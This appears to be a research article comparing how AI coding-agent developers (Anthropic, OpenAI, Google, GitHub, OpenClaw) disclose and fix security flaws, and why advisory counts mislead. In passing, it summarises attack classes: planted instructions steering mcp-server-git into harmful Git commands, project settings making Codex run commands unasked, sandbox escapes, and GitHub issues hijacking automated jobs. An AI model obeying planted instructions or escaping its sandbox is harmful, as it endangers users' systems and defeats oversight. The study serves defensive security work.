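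Most of Anthropic's advisories on Claude Code contain a standard sentence about automatic updates. Most readers can tell from it that they don't need to do anything, and it implies that the fix was released before the advisory. It doesn't include how many people had updated or how long that took, so researchers can't use it to measure uptake.

The sentence is also missing from many CVE records. OSV (2026) includes it in the GitHub entry for CVE-2026-33068, the flaw fixed in 2.1.53, but the description in stack.watch's list omits it, ending with the patched version number. The original advisory is therefore a better source for studying what developers tell their users.

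Copies of Claude Code inside other companies' products may not update themselves. The software company Red Hat reports that its product OpenShift Lightspeed shipped with Claude Code 2.1.123, which had the flaw that let one user overwrite another's files. Anthropic had fixed the flaw in 2.1.128. Another Red Hat product, Dev Spaces, shipped with 2.1.138 and was not affected. Users of these products depend on Red Hat to install the fix.

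Databases also date the same flaw differently. Red Hat opened a ticket for CVE-2026-55607, the sandbox flaw involving Git worktrees, on 29 June 2026, according to its *Arbitrary code execution through git directory confusion* (2026). GitLab dates its entry to 24 July, 25 days later. GitHub's review queue probably caused much of that delay, since GitLab's entry links to GitHub's and reviews were taking about a month at the time.

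### Anthropic's server for Git

Anthropic also publishes reference MCP servers, which show programmers how to build their own. One of them, mcp-server-git, lets a model work with projects in Git, the most widely used system for recording changes to code. He et al. include three mcp-server-git flaws in their dataset, CVE-2025-68143 to CVE-2025-68145, and rate all three critical.

They describe two of the flaws in detail. The server passed some of a model's input to Git commands without checking it properly, so planted instructions could lead to harmful commands. It also failed to enforce a setting meant to restrict the model to one project. Version 2025.12.17 fixed both flaws by checking the input more strictly and comparing each project path with the permitted one before doing anything else. The version number suggests a release on or about 17 December 2025.

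Claude Code has had both kinds of flaw, so two Anthropic products shared the same weaknesses. Programmers may also copy a reference server's code, including its flaws, into their own servers. Anthropic's update does not fix those copies, and the three CVE records list only the original.

### Codex CLI

OpenAI publishes Codex CLI's source code, so outsiders can examine its fixes more closely than Claude Code's. Codex CLI's official record is shorter, though, and other organisations wrote much of it.

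OpenAI published an advisory for one of the early flaws, CVE-2025-59532. Codex could treat a folder chosen by the model as the limit of its sandbox, even if the user had started work in a different folder. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.39.0 by basing the limit on the folder where the user started. GitLab reproduces the advisory, with links to the fixing commit and the release. CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives the publication date as 19 September 2025. OpenAI thanks Tzanko Matev in the advisory for finding the flaw but does not give the date he reported it, so the response time is unknown.

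A month earlier, the software company JFrog had assigned an identifier to another sandbox flaw. OSV's *Unsafe symlink following in restricted workspace-write sandbox leads to RCE* (2025) explains that Codex followed symbolic links out of the folder where it was allowed to write. The flaw is similar to several in Claude Code.

The record for CVE-2025-61260 is the most misleading. Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *Command Injection via Project-Local Configuration*, report that a project could make Codex use settings from the project's folder and run commands listed there without asking the user. The pair, who also work for Check Point, told OpenAI on 7 August 2025. Thirteen days later, OpenAI released a fix in version 0.23.0, and Mill and Vanunu confirmed that it worked. They published their account on 1 December.

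The CVE record appeared only on 14 April 2026, 237 days after the fix. GCVE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) shows that MITRE assigned the identifier and that the record cites only Check Point's post. The record also wrongly lists version 0.23.0 as affected. GitLab's *OpenAI Codex CLI enables code execution through malicious MCP* (2026) repeats this error and states that no solution is available, whereas Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting @openai/codex package* (2026) tells users to install 0.23.0. A researcher who used only GitLab's entry would count the flaw as still open, although OpenAI fixed it in 13 days.

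OpenAI's August fix stopped projects from redirecting Codex to their own settings, but project settings led to another vulnerability. AVID's *OpenAI Codex CLI Notify Field Configuration Remote Code Execution* (2026), a 16 January 2026 entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a setting that let a project choose a command for Codex to run after finishing a task. Because this was a different setting, the August fix may have been sound for the route Check Point reported. However, the fix did not settle which settings Codex should accept from a project the user has no reason to trust.

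### A sandbox report that OpenAI rejected

In 2026 another flaw in Codex's sandbox led to a well-documented refusal. On 24 February the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to developers, told OpenAI that a malicious project could escape the sandbox through the part of Codex that runs JavaScript. The programme published the exchange in *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026).

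OpenAI reproduced the behaviour by 6 April, but a week later rejected the report as out of scope for its bug bounty programme. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it did not accept rewards and asked when OpenAI would fix the flaw. OpenAI then gave a different reason, that the flaw was not in the default Codex product. The Zero Day Initiative published its warning on 28 April, 63 days after the report, with no fix to recommend.

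OpenAI's second reason deserves more weight than its first, because a bounty rule determines whether a finder gets paid, and no payment was at stake. Fixing the flaw may be less urgent if few people use the affected part of Codex. But the sandbox fails for those who do, and OpenAI's own staff had confirmed the behaviour, so a study should count the flaw as unfixed on 28 April.

### Coding agents at Pwn2Own

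Pwn2Own is a contest run by the Zero Day Initiative in which researchers attack current products in front of judges. The May 2026 contest in Berlin included a category for coding agents. According to Trend Micro, five teams attacked Codex, four attacked Claude Code and two attacked Cursor.

The Codex attacks led to several public records. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) and a separate advisory with the same title describe flaws in how Codex handled configuration files. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) concerns input that Codex passed to Git. All three advisories came out on 10 September, 100 days after the recorded date of the organisers' report to OpenAI, 2 June. OpenAI had issued an update by then, but the advisories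 don't give its date.

OpenAI may have learned of some flaws before 2 June. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that Sina Kheirkhah, who found one of the configuration flaws, successfully attacked Codex on 15 May. If OpenAI received the details that day, its response could have taken up to 118 days.

Zero Day Initiative's *Published Advisories* lists a fourth Codex flaw from 10 September, also about configuration, and a fifth from 13 November. The November flaw, CVE-2026-110930, affects Codex's graphical version. The list has no entry for Claude Code between 24 August and 13 November, but that doesn't show Claude Code resisted the attacks better.

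On the contest's last day, two teams successfully attacked Claude Code with flaws that somebody had already found, which the organisers call a collision. Childs writes that one flaw matched an earlier attempt at the contest and that the other "had been previously disclosed". Trend Micro reports that both had come up earlier in the competition. Anthropic may have known about the second flaw before the contest without having fixed it in the current version, or the flaw may have come up only a day or two earlier, leaving no time for a fix. Collisions give the organisers little new to publish, which could explain part of the difference between the two companies' records.

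The contest is better evidence of the kinds of flaws these products have. Trend Micro traces the problems in all three agents to similar sources, especially the older developer tools they rely on, whose features became dangerous once an agent could use them. Different researchers, working at different times, also found a similar flaw in Codex and Claude Code, which both gave too much power to files inside a project.

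### Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot

The security company Intruder collects social media posts about CVE records. Posts from August 2026 describe a flaw in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal (CVE-2026-12537), and another in Claude Code (CVE-2026-54316). According to one post, both flaws have the maximum severity of 10, and a single GitHub issue could take over a project's automated jobs. These posts are weak evidence for the details, but they show that both flaws have CVE identifiers.

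The attacks in Comment and Control also began with text that outsiders could write on GitHub, and those flaws had no identifiers in April 2026. Google and Anthropic may since have become more willing to announce such flaws, or the August cases may have better fitted the usual definition of a vulnerability, but two records are not enough to tell.

According to another post, CVE-2026-54316 affected Claude Code from version 0.2.54 until version 2.1.163 fixed it. Version 0.2.54 came before 1.0.4, released on 28 May 2025, and 2.1.163 came after 2.1.88, released on 31 March 2026. If the post is right, the exposure time was more than 307 days.

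GitHub Copilot is several products, and their flaws are not all recorded in one place. Microsoft handles reports about Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, while GitHub can change the hosted coding agent without releasing a version or an advisory. A search of repository advisories could easily miss flaws in both products, so finding few Copilot records there would be weak evidence of how many flaws GitHub has fixed.

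### Comparing the companies

The table gives the dated cases for all four companies. "Not published" means that neither the developer nor the advisory gives the date.

| Product and flaw | Reported | Fixed | Details published | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, unclear warning | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025, by Anthropic | 36 days |
| Claude Code, MCP servers (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025, by Anthropic | 19 days |
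| Claude Code, access key (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026, by Anthropic | 61 days |
| Codex CLI, project settings (CVE-2025-61260) | 7 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 1 December 2025, by Check Point | 13 days |
| Codex CLI, sandbox folder (CVE-2025-59532) | Not published | By 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025, by OpenAI | Unknown |
| Codex, JavaScript sandbox | 24 February 2026 | Unfixed on 28 April 2026 | 28 April 2026, by the Zero Day Initiative | More than 63 days |
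| Codex, three flaws from Pwn2Own | 2 June 2026 | Not published | 10 September 2026, by the Zero Day Initiative | At most 100 days from the recorded report |
| Gemini CLI Action, Comment and Control | 29 October 2025 | Not published | April 2026, by Guan | Unknown |
| GitHub Copilot Agent, Comment and Control | 8 February 2026 | No fix announced by mid-April 2026 | April 2026, by Guan | Unknown |

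The four Check Point reports allow the fairest comparison of speed because they concern similar flaws and Check Point recorded all the dates. OpenAI took 13 days to fix its one flaw, and Anthropic took between 19 and 61 days to fix each of its three. But Anthropic fixed another flaw, Claude Code's overly broad list of permitted commands, in two days, so OpenAI's 13 days falls within Anthropic's range. The repairs also differed in size, since OpenAI blocked one way of redirecting Codex's settings, while Anthropic had to delay all of Claude Code's network requests to protect the access key. These cases do not show that either company is generally faster.

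There is better evidence that the companies differ in what they announce. Anthropic published an advisory for each of Check Point's three reports within 24 days of the fix. Check Point itself published the first detailed account of the Codex flaw it reported, 103 days after the fix, and the later CVE record cites no advisory from OpenAI. OpenAI did announce Matev's sandbox flaw, so it has no general rule against advisories for Codex. Anthropic was slow to announce some flaws and seems never to have announced one of Guan's. Still, Anthropic's advisories are a fuller record than OpenAI's of the flaws that outsiders reported in 2025.

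Codex has at least eight CVE records and Claude Code has more than 30, but these totals depend on how each company discloses flaws as well as how secure its product is. Each new advisory from Anthropic adds to Claude Code's total, while a Codex flaw that OpenAI fixes without an advisory may have no CVE record unless someone else requests an identifier.

Silent fixes are easier to find in Codex because its code is public. The security company Aikido lists three Codex repairs that had no CVE identifier when it found them. Its entry *@openai/codex is vulnerable to Incorrect Permission Assignment for Critical Resource* describes a sandbox that left important project files open to changes, a flaw OpenAI fixed in version 0.81.0. The other two flaws, fixed in versions 0.136.0 and 0.139.0, involve command checks and the sandbox's file and network limits.

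The flaw OpenAI fixed in Codex 0.81.0 resembles one that Anthropic announced, CVE-2026-25725, in which sandboxed code could create a settings file that Claude Code would apply after a restart. GitHub rates Anthropic's flaw as high severity, while Aikido rates OpenAI's as low risk. The details may justify some of that gap. Any count of CVE records would still miss OpenAI's fix. Nobody can search Claude Code's source for similar fixes in the same way, so the three known silent fixes in Codex are not evidence that OpenAI makes more of them than Anthropic.

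## Why advisory counts do not rank developers by security

Claude Code has 30-odd CVE records, far fewer than the open-source agent OpenClaw. For the first half of 2026, the Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman (gregkh, 2026) counted 495 records for OpenClaw, 843 for Microsoft and 284 for Apple. OpenClaw is one program, first released in November 2025, while Apple makes several operating systems, so OpenClaw is very unlikely to have more flaws than all of Apple's software. The number of records also depends on how hard people search for flaws and how many the developer publishes.

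### What goes into a count

A simple model separates these influences:

published advisories = existing flaws × share found × share reported × share published

People discover only some of the existing flaws and report only some of those to the developer, who then publishes advisories for only some of the reported flaws. Two more hypothetical developers, C and D, show how much these proportions matter.

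| | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Existing flaws | 50 | 200 |
| Share found | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share reported | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share published | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Published advisories | About 32 | 6 |
| Flaws nobody has found | 10 | 160 |

Developer D has four times as many flaws as C but less than a fifth as many advisories. Someone who sees only D's six advisories can't calculate that D has 200 flaws without knowing the three shares. If the shares multiplied to 0.3 instead of 0.03, six advisories would mean 20 flaws.

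OpenClaw has released enough figures for a rough estimate of one share in the model, the share of real reported flaws that a developer publishes. OpenClaw says that between 10 January and 30 April 2026 it received 1,309 reports, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 undecided. It therefore published 41% of all reports, but the share in the model excludes false ones. If every closed report was invalid and the 28 undecided ones were valid, OpenClaw had published 95% of the real flaws reported to it. If one in ten of the closed reports was also valid, the share drops to 84%.

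Only OpenClaw's own team judged the closed reports, and some of the team's examples, such as complaints that plugins can run code, are disputes about what an agent should be allowed to do. Still, even the lower estimate is high. According to gregkh, most commercial companies request CVE identifiers only for flaws they rate "high", while open-source projects have to report everything because they can't know how people use their code. If so, Apple's 284 records and OpenClaw's 495 are counts of different things.

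### OpenClaw's three waves

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) is the fullest study of these advisories. It classifies 470 advisories dated between 31 January and 15 April 2026 and divides them into three waves. The first wave, up to 16 February, had 73. The second added 150 by the end of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes from the first, and the third added 247.

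The paper describes the advisories as "filed", but they must be the published ones. In *State of the Claw*, a talk from the same spring, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said the project had received 1,142 reports and published roughly 469.

Suwansathit and colleagues also call the first wave a coordinated audit, which is hard to reconcile with the reporter credits on the advisories. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort checked who had reported the 73 advisories published by mid-February. His company, AISLE, had found 15 with its AI system, the next most active reporter had 9, and 31 of the credits went to people outside the top six. The first wave looks more like many people separately examining a suddenly famous program. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), one maintainer recalls contributors who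 ran "automated software factories" that searched the project for issues.

The searchers' attention moved as the weeks passed. Suwansathit and colleagues compare all 470 advisories with a snapshot of 190 from February.

| Part of OpenClaw | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, the server that connects the other parts | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Connections to messaging services | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
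| Check on which commands may run | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Passing the model's requests to tools | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Sandbox | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Plugins and skills (add-on instructions) | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Material the model reads | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
| Three other parts | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The command check had the most advisories in February but only the third most by April. Researchers found 31 more flaws in it between those months, so it had not become safer. It dropped because they found even more in the gateway and the messaging connections. If the ranking of components within one program can change this much in two months, so can a ranking of developers based on the same kind of count.

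Advisory counts also depend on the database. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) reported 255 advisories on OpenClaw's page in March. VulnCheck had just asked to handle 170 that had no CVE identifier, and an OpenClaw maintainer had replied that GitHub's own identifiers were "fine at this stage, thanks." MITRE turned down the bulk request because the procedure was meant for individual vulnerabilities. At that point, a count of CVE records would have included only about a third of OpenClaw's advisories. Some of the later growth to 495 therefore came from the assignment of identifiers to flaws that were already public.

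### One design choice, many advisories

OpenClaw takes instructions through 15 messaging services, including Telegram, Slack and Discord, and its owner can list the people allowed to instruct it. The code for each service checked the list in its own way. In 13 of the February advisories, the code accepted a display name or username, which people can change, instead of the permanent number that the service assigns to each account. A stranger who took a name on the list could then give the agent orders.

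Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 of these advisories. Ten further advisories concern messages that OpenClaw accepted without proper proof that they came from the messaging service, and 12 concern leaked credentials or unsafe content passed to the agent. The paper traces all 35 to the same design choice, deciding whom or what to trust separately at each point in the code. The total could therefore be 35, three or one, depending on whether a reader counts advisories, kinds of mistake or design choices.

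Between 22 and 24 February, OpenClaw's developers also fixed three ways around the command check, each in a separate change. All three exploited the assumption that a program can tell what a command will do by reading its text. The nine flaws in Claude Code's command checks probably come from much the same assumption.

Counting advisories can also understate a problem. Three weaknesses in OpenClaw's gateway and the program that runs the gateway's commands, each rated moderate or high, together gave an attacker a route from a model's request to control of the user's computer. Each part trusted the part before it, and no single check covered the whole route.

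The best unit to count depends on the research question. Users need a list of advisories, because each may require an update. To judge how completely a developer fixes flaws, it is more useful to count root causes and check whether the fix for one advisory removed the mistake behind the others. Design choices are the right unit for comparing how two products work, but they are the hardest to count consistently. Two researchers could easily group the same 35 advisories differently, so a study that counts root causes should report how well its annotators agreed.

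Developers also differ in how many flaws they group into one advisory. One advisory for PraisonAI, a Python framework for building agents, covered four vulnerable functions. The fix was incomplete, which led to a second advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2908* (2026). OpenClaw publishes a separate advisory for each messaging service. If PraisonAI had similarly separated its flaws by function, its first advisory could have been four.

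Researchers can reduce the problem by repeating their analysis with each package counted once, as Afonso and colleagues did for the size of vulnerable JavaScript packages. In 2026 the median size was 20,600 lines of code when they counted every advisory, 10,900 when they left out OpenClaw and 6,100 when they counted each package once. The five packages with the most advisories accounted for 32% of that year's total, up from 7% in 2021, so a few projects can now determine the result of a study that counts advisories.

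### PraisonAI's 120 advisories

PraisonAI had more advisories than its size would suggest, judging by OpenClaw. In *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, Costa counted 120 across PraisonAI's three packages in the first half of 2026, 38 of them published on 18 June. The figures come from an export of GitHub's vulnerability database by Costa's employer, Safety, which sells a vulnerability database itself. An index by the security company Corgea lists 100 advisories for the main package by August, including one labelled a duplicate, which is broadly consistent with Costa's count of 76 by the end of June.

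The dates and style of the reports suggest a systematic audit. Many trace an attacker's input line by line through the code. In one, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3517*, the reporter included a "non-duplicate analysis" after searching 51 earlier advisories for the package. Costa notes that one cannot tell from the records whether an AI system did the work.

GitHub's database rates 83% of PraisonAI's 120 advisories as high or critical, and lists a fixed version for every one. A ranking by advisory count would put PraisonAI last among Python packages, although its maintainers had responded to every advisory counted. A similar framework that nobody had audited would rank near the top. Two established Python libraries, aiohttp and pypdf, had 29 and 26 advisories in the same period, but almost none were rated high or critical, so even similar totals can reflect quite different risks.

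### How far AI-assisted auditing explains the rise

Segal and colleagues found 10,492 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database dated between 1 January and 23 September 2026. In each of the three previous years, the total was between 3,376 and 3,693. OpenClaw's 629 advisories are 6% of the 2026 figure, so OpenClaw alone does not explain the increase.

Totals for earlier years vary between sources. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* counts advisories by the year of review and separates new reports from a backlog of older ones. By that count, the total fell 22%, from 5,235 in 2024 to 4,101 in 2025, while new reports rose 19%. A researcher who used only the combined total would have seen a decline just before the surge.

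There is good evidence that AI tools account for much of the surge. In *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity (2026) found that CVE records had risen by 563% for Google's Chrome browser, 157% for Mozilla and 476% for GitHub's open-source projects. Mozilla has said that its engineers used AI models to search Firefox for flaws. Garrity thinks the same is likely for Chrome but found no confirmation. By Fort's count, one AI system found 15 of OpenClaw's first 73 published flaws, so AI tools found at least that many.

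The reports are also mostly sound. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, closed its bug bounty in February because of junk reports. In *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), he writes that reports since March have been more numerous and better. GitHub kept assigning CVE identifiers to 91–94% of requests throughout the surge, which would be unlikely if AI tools were mainly producing nonsense.

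More people are also reporting vulnerabilities. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) reports GitHub's finding that vulnerability reports quadrupled in early 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of people reporting and the number of projects they examined each more than doubled. The average number of reports per person therefore grew, but less than twofold. AI tools could explain both increases, by making experienced researchers faster and by letting beginners find real flaws, but these figures don't show how much is due to the tools and how much to a general growth of interest.

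CVE counts also rise for reasons unrelated to how people find flaws. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) mentions that GitHub and VulnCheck have expanded their cataloguing and added old records, that there is more software, and that some open-source projects are getting serious security attention for the first time. The forecast in its title comes from the security association FIRST and is more than 46% above FIRST's original estimate for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). Afonso and colleagues consider AI-assisted auditing a plausible cause but say their data cannot establish it.

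AI-assisted auditing is probably the largest cause of the increase in advisories, though nobody can yet quantify its contribution. In the model, it raises the share of flaws that are found. If that share rises from 0.2 to 0.8, a developer's advisories quadruple even if its code has no new flaws. Comparing a developer's 2024 and 2026 totals is therefore as risky as comparing totals from different developers.

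### Adjusting for code size and audit effort

A larger program has more places for mistakes, so an obvious correction is to divide the advisory count by the lines of code. Stenberg, posting as bagder on a social network, tried this for Linux and curl, probably in 2024. Linux had 38 million lines and about 3,100 CVE records a year, and curl had 170,000 lines and about 13. Both come to roughly eight records a year per 100,000 lines, though their totals differ by a factor of more than 200.

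By the same calculation, OpenClaw still has a far higher rate than Linux. A commenter on gregkh's post gives its size as 382,000 lines, which gives about 130 records per 100,000 lines in six months, compared with 6 for Linux. (OpenClaw is about a hundred times smaller than Linux, not ten times as the commenter says.) Some of this difference surely reflects weaker code. Suwansathit and colleagues found, for example, that OpenClaw originally passed sandbox settings on without checking them, and its developers had to add a new module to check them. But dividing by code size does not account for Linux's decades of repairs or the extraordinary amount of attention OpenClaw received in its first months.

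Linux is also an awkward baseline for comparison. In the replies to bagder, another kernel developer objects that the project treats nearly every change marked as a fix as a possible vulnerability. Two projects with different standards for a CVE record will have different numbers of CVEs per line of code even if their code is equally safe.

Adjusting for audit effort would be better, for instance by counting valid flaws per week of expert time or per thousand dollars spent running an AI system. Auditors rarely publish these figures, and the method matters as much as the effort. Garrity reports that Anthropic's Mythos model produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, of which Stenberg's team accepted one. AISLE later announced six CVEs in curl, after systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. AISLE sells its system and has an interest in the comparison, but a low count from one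 auditor is still weak evidence that few flaws remain.

The trend in findings during one long audit may be more informative than the total. If the same method finds fewer valid flaws each week, there are probably fewer left that it can detect. OpenClaw says its incoming reports have dropped significantly and credits its security work. That may be right, although some researchers may have moved on to newer projects.

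### Reporting one class of flaw to several developers

Testing several products for the same class of flaw would give a more direct comparison. One team would spend the same time on each product, use the same method, and send every affected developer an equally detailed report on the same day. It would record which products had the flaw, which developers accepted the report, how long each took, whether the fix blocked variations of the attack, and whether an advisory appeared. Because the same people would do the searching and reporting, most of the remaining differences would come from the products and their developers.

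Comment and Control came close to this, although Guan and his colleagues spread their reports to the three companies over nearly four months. In July 2026 AISLE announced that it had found a flaw in the code editors Cursor, Microsoft's VS Code and Google's Antigravity that let an attacker run code after a single click. Cursor and Antigravity both build on VS Code's source code, so they may have inherited the flaw. If so, the three products share one programming mistake, and the interesting comparison is how soon each company delivered the fix.

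This method measures only the class of flaw it tests. A product that handles file paths well may still check commands poorly, so a fair comparison would need to test several classes, chosen before the team knows the results.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Two audits of the same program can give an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in a first catch, release them, and count how many marked fish are in a second catch.

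Suppose one audit finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second audit found 12 of the first audit's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 30 flaws are also 30% of the total:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The audits found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 remain unfound. Because only 12 flaws appeared in both audits, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, and a rough 95% range for the total, found and unfound, is 65 to 130.

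The larger problem is the assumption that the audits are independent, meaning that the second audit is no more likely to find a flaw the first one found than any other flaw. Some flaws are easier to find, and both auditors will tend to find those. Suppose the program has 200 flaws, of which 40 are easy to find and 160 are hard.

| | Easy flaws (40) | Hard flaws (160) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit finds | 24 (60%) | 16 (10%) | 40 |
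| Second audit finds | 18 (45%) | 12 (7.5%) | 30 |
| Expected in common | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

The results are again 40, 30 and 12, so the formula still gives 100, but the true number is 200. Two audits that use the same AI model are especially likely to miss the same things, so the method works best with auditors who work very differently. Even then, it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

Published advisories can also cause the opposite error, making the estimated total too high, because they understate the overlap between audits. Developers close later reports of a known flaw as duplicates, often without crediting the second finder. Careful reporters avoid submitting duplicates, as the one who searched PraisonAI's earlier advisories did. If a flaw is fixed after the first audit, the second audit can't find it.

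Fort's credits for OpenClaw show how unstable the result can be. They total 75 for 73 advisories, because a few advisories credit more than one independent reporter. If AISLE shared two of its 15 findings with other reporters, the others found 60 flaws, and the formula gives 450. If it shared only one, the others found 59, and the estimate rises to 885. A usable estimate would need OpenClaw's private record of duplicate reports. Duplicates are valuable data for this purpose, although several speakers at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) complained about the work they cause. Developers could publish the number of duplicates without revealing any details of the flaws.

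### The incentive to publish less

Readers draw opposite conclusions from similar vulnerability counts for OpenClaw. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* presents 433 CVE records as evidence that the software is beyond repair. A commenter on Greg Kroah-Hartman's post calls the number "honestly scary" for such a new project. Kroah-Hartman praises OpenClaw for documenting its flaws so thoroughly.

If people take a high advisory count as a sign of poor security, developers have a reason to publish less. Developer C could halve its total by announcing 45% of the reported flaws instead of 90%. It would then rank as more secure, although its code would be no safer and its users would know less about which versions to avoid. Companies that sell closed products can withhold advisories most easily.

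People who find flaws have the opposite incentive. Steinberger complains that every CVE in OpenClaw is "a career trophy" and that the security industry rewards people for disclosing flaws but not for repairing them. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his figures partly support him. Of the 109 reports marked critical by the end of April, OpenClaw published 14 and closed the other 95 as invalid. Speakers at the CVE Program's forum also wanted stronger rewards for fixes.

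Publishing better figures would weaken both incentives. A developer could state how many reports it received, accepted, rejected and closed as duplicates, and how many accepted flaws are still open. OpenClaw has already released some of these figures. Jerry Gamblin, who runs an independent tracker of OpenClaw's advisories, added the version that fixed each flaw after researchers told him that readers were mistaking the total number of advisories for the number of unpatched flaws.
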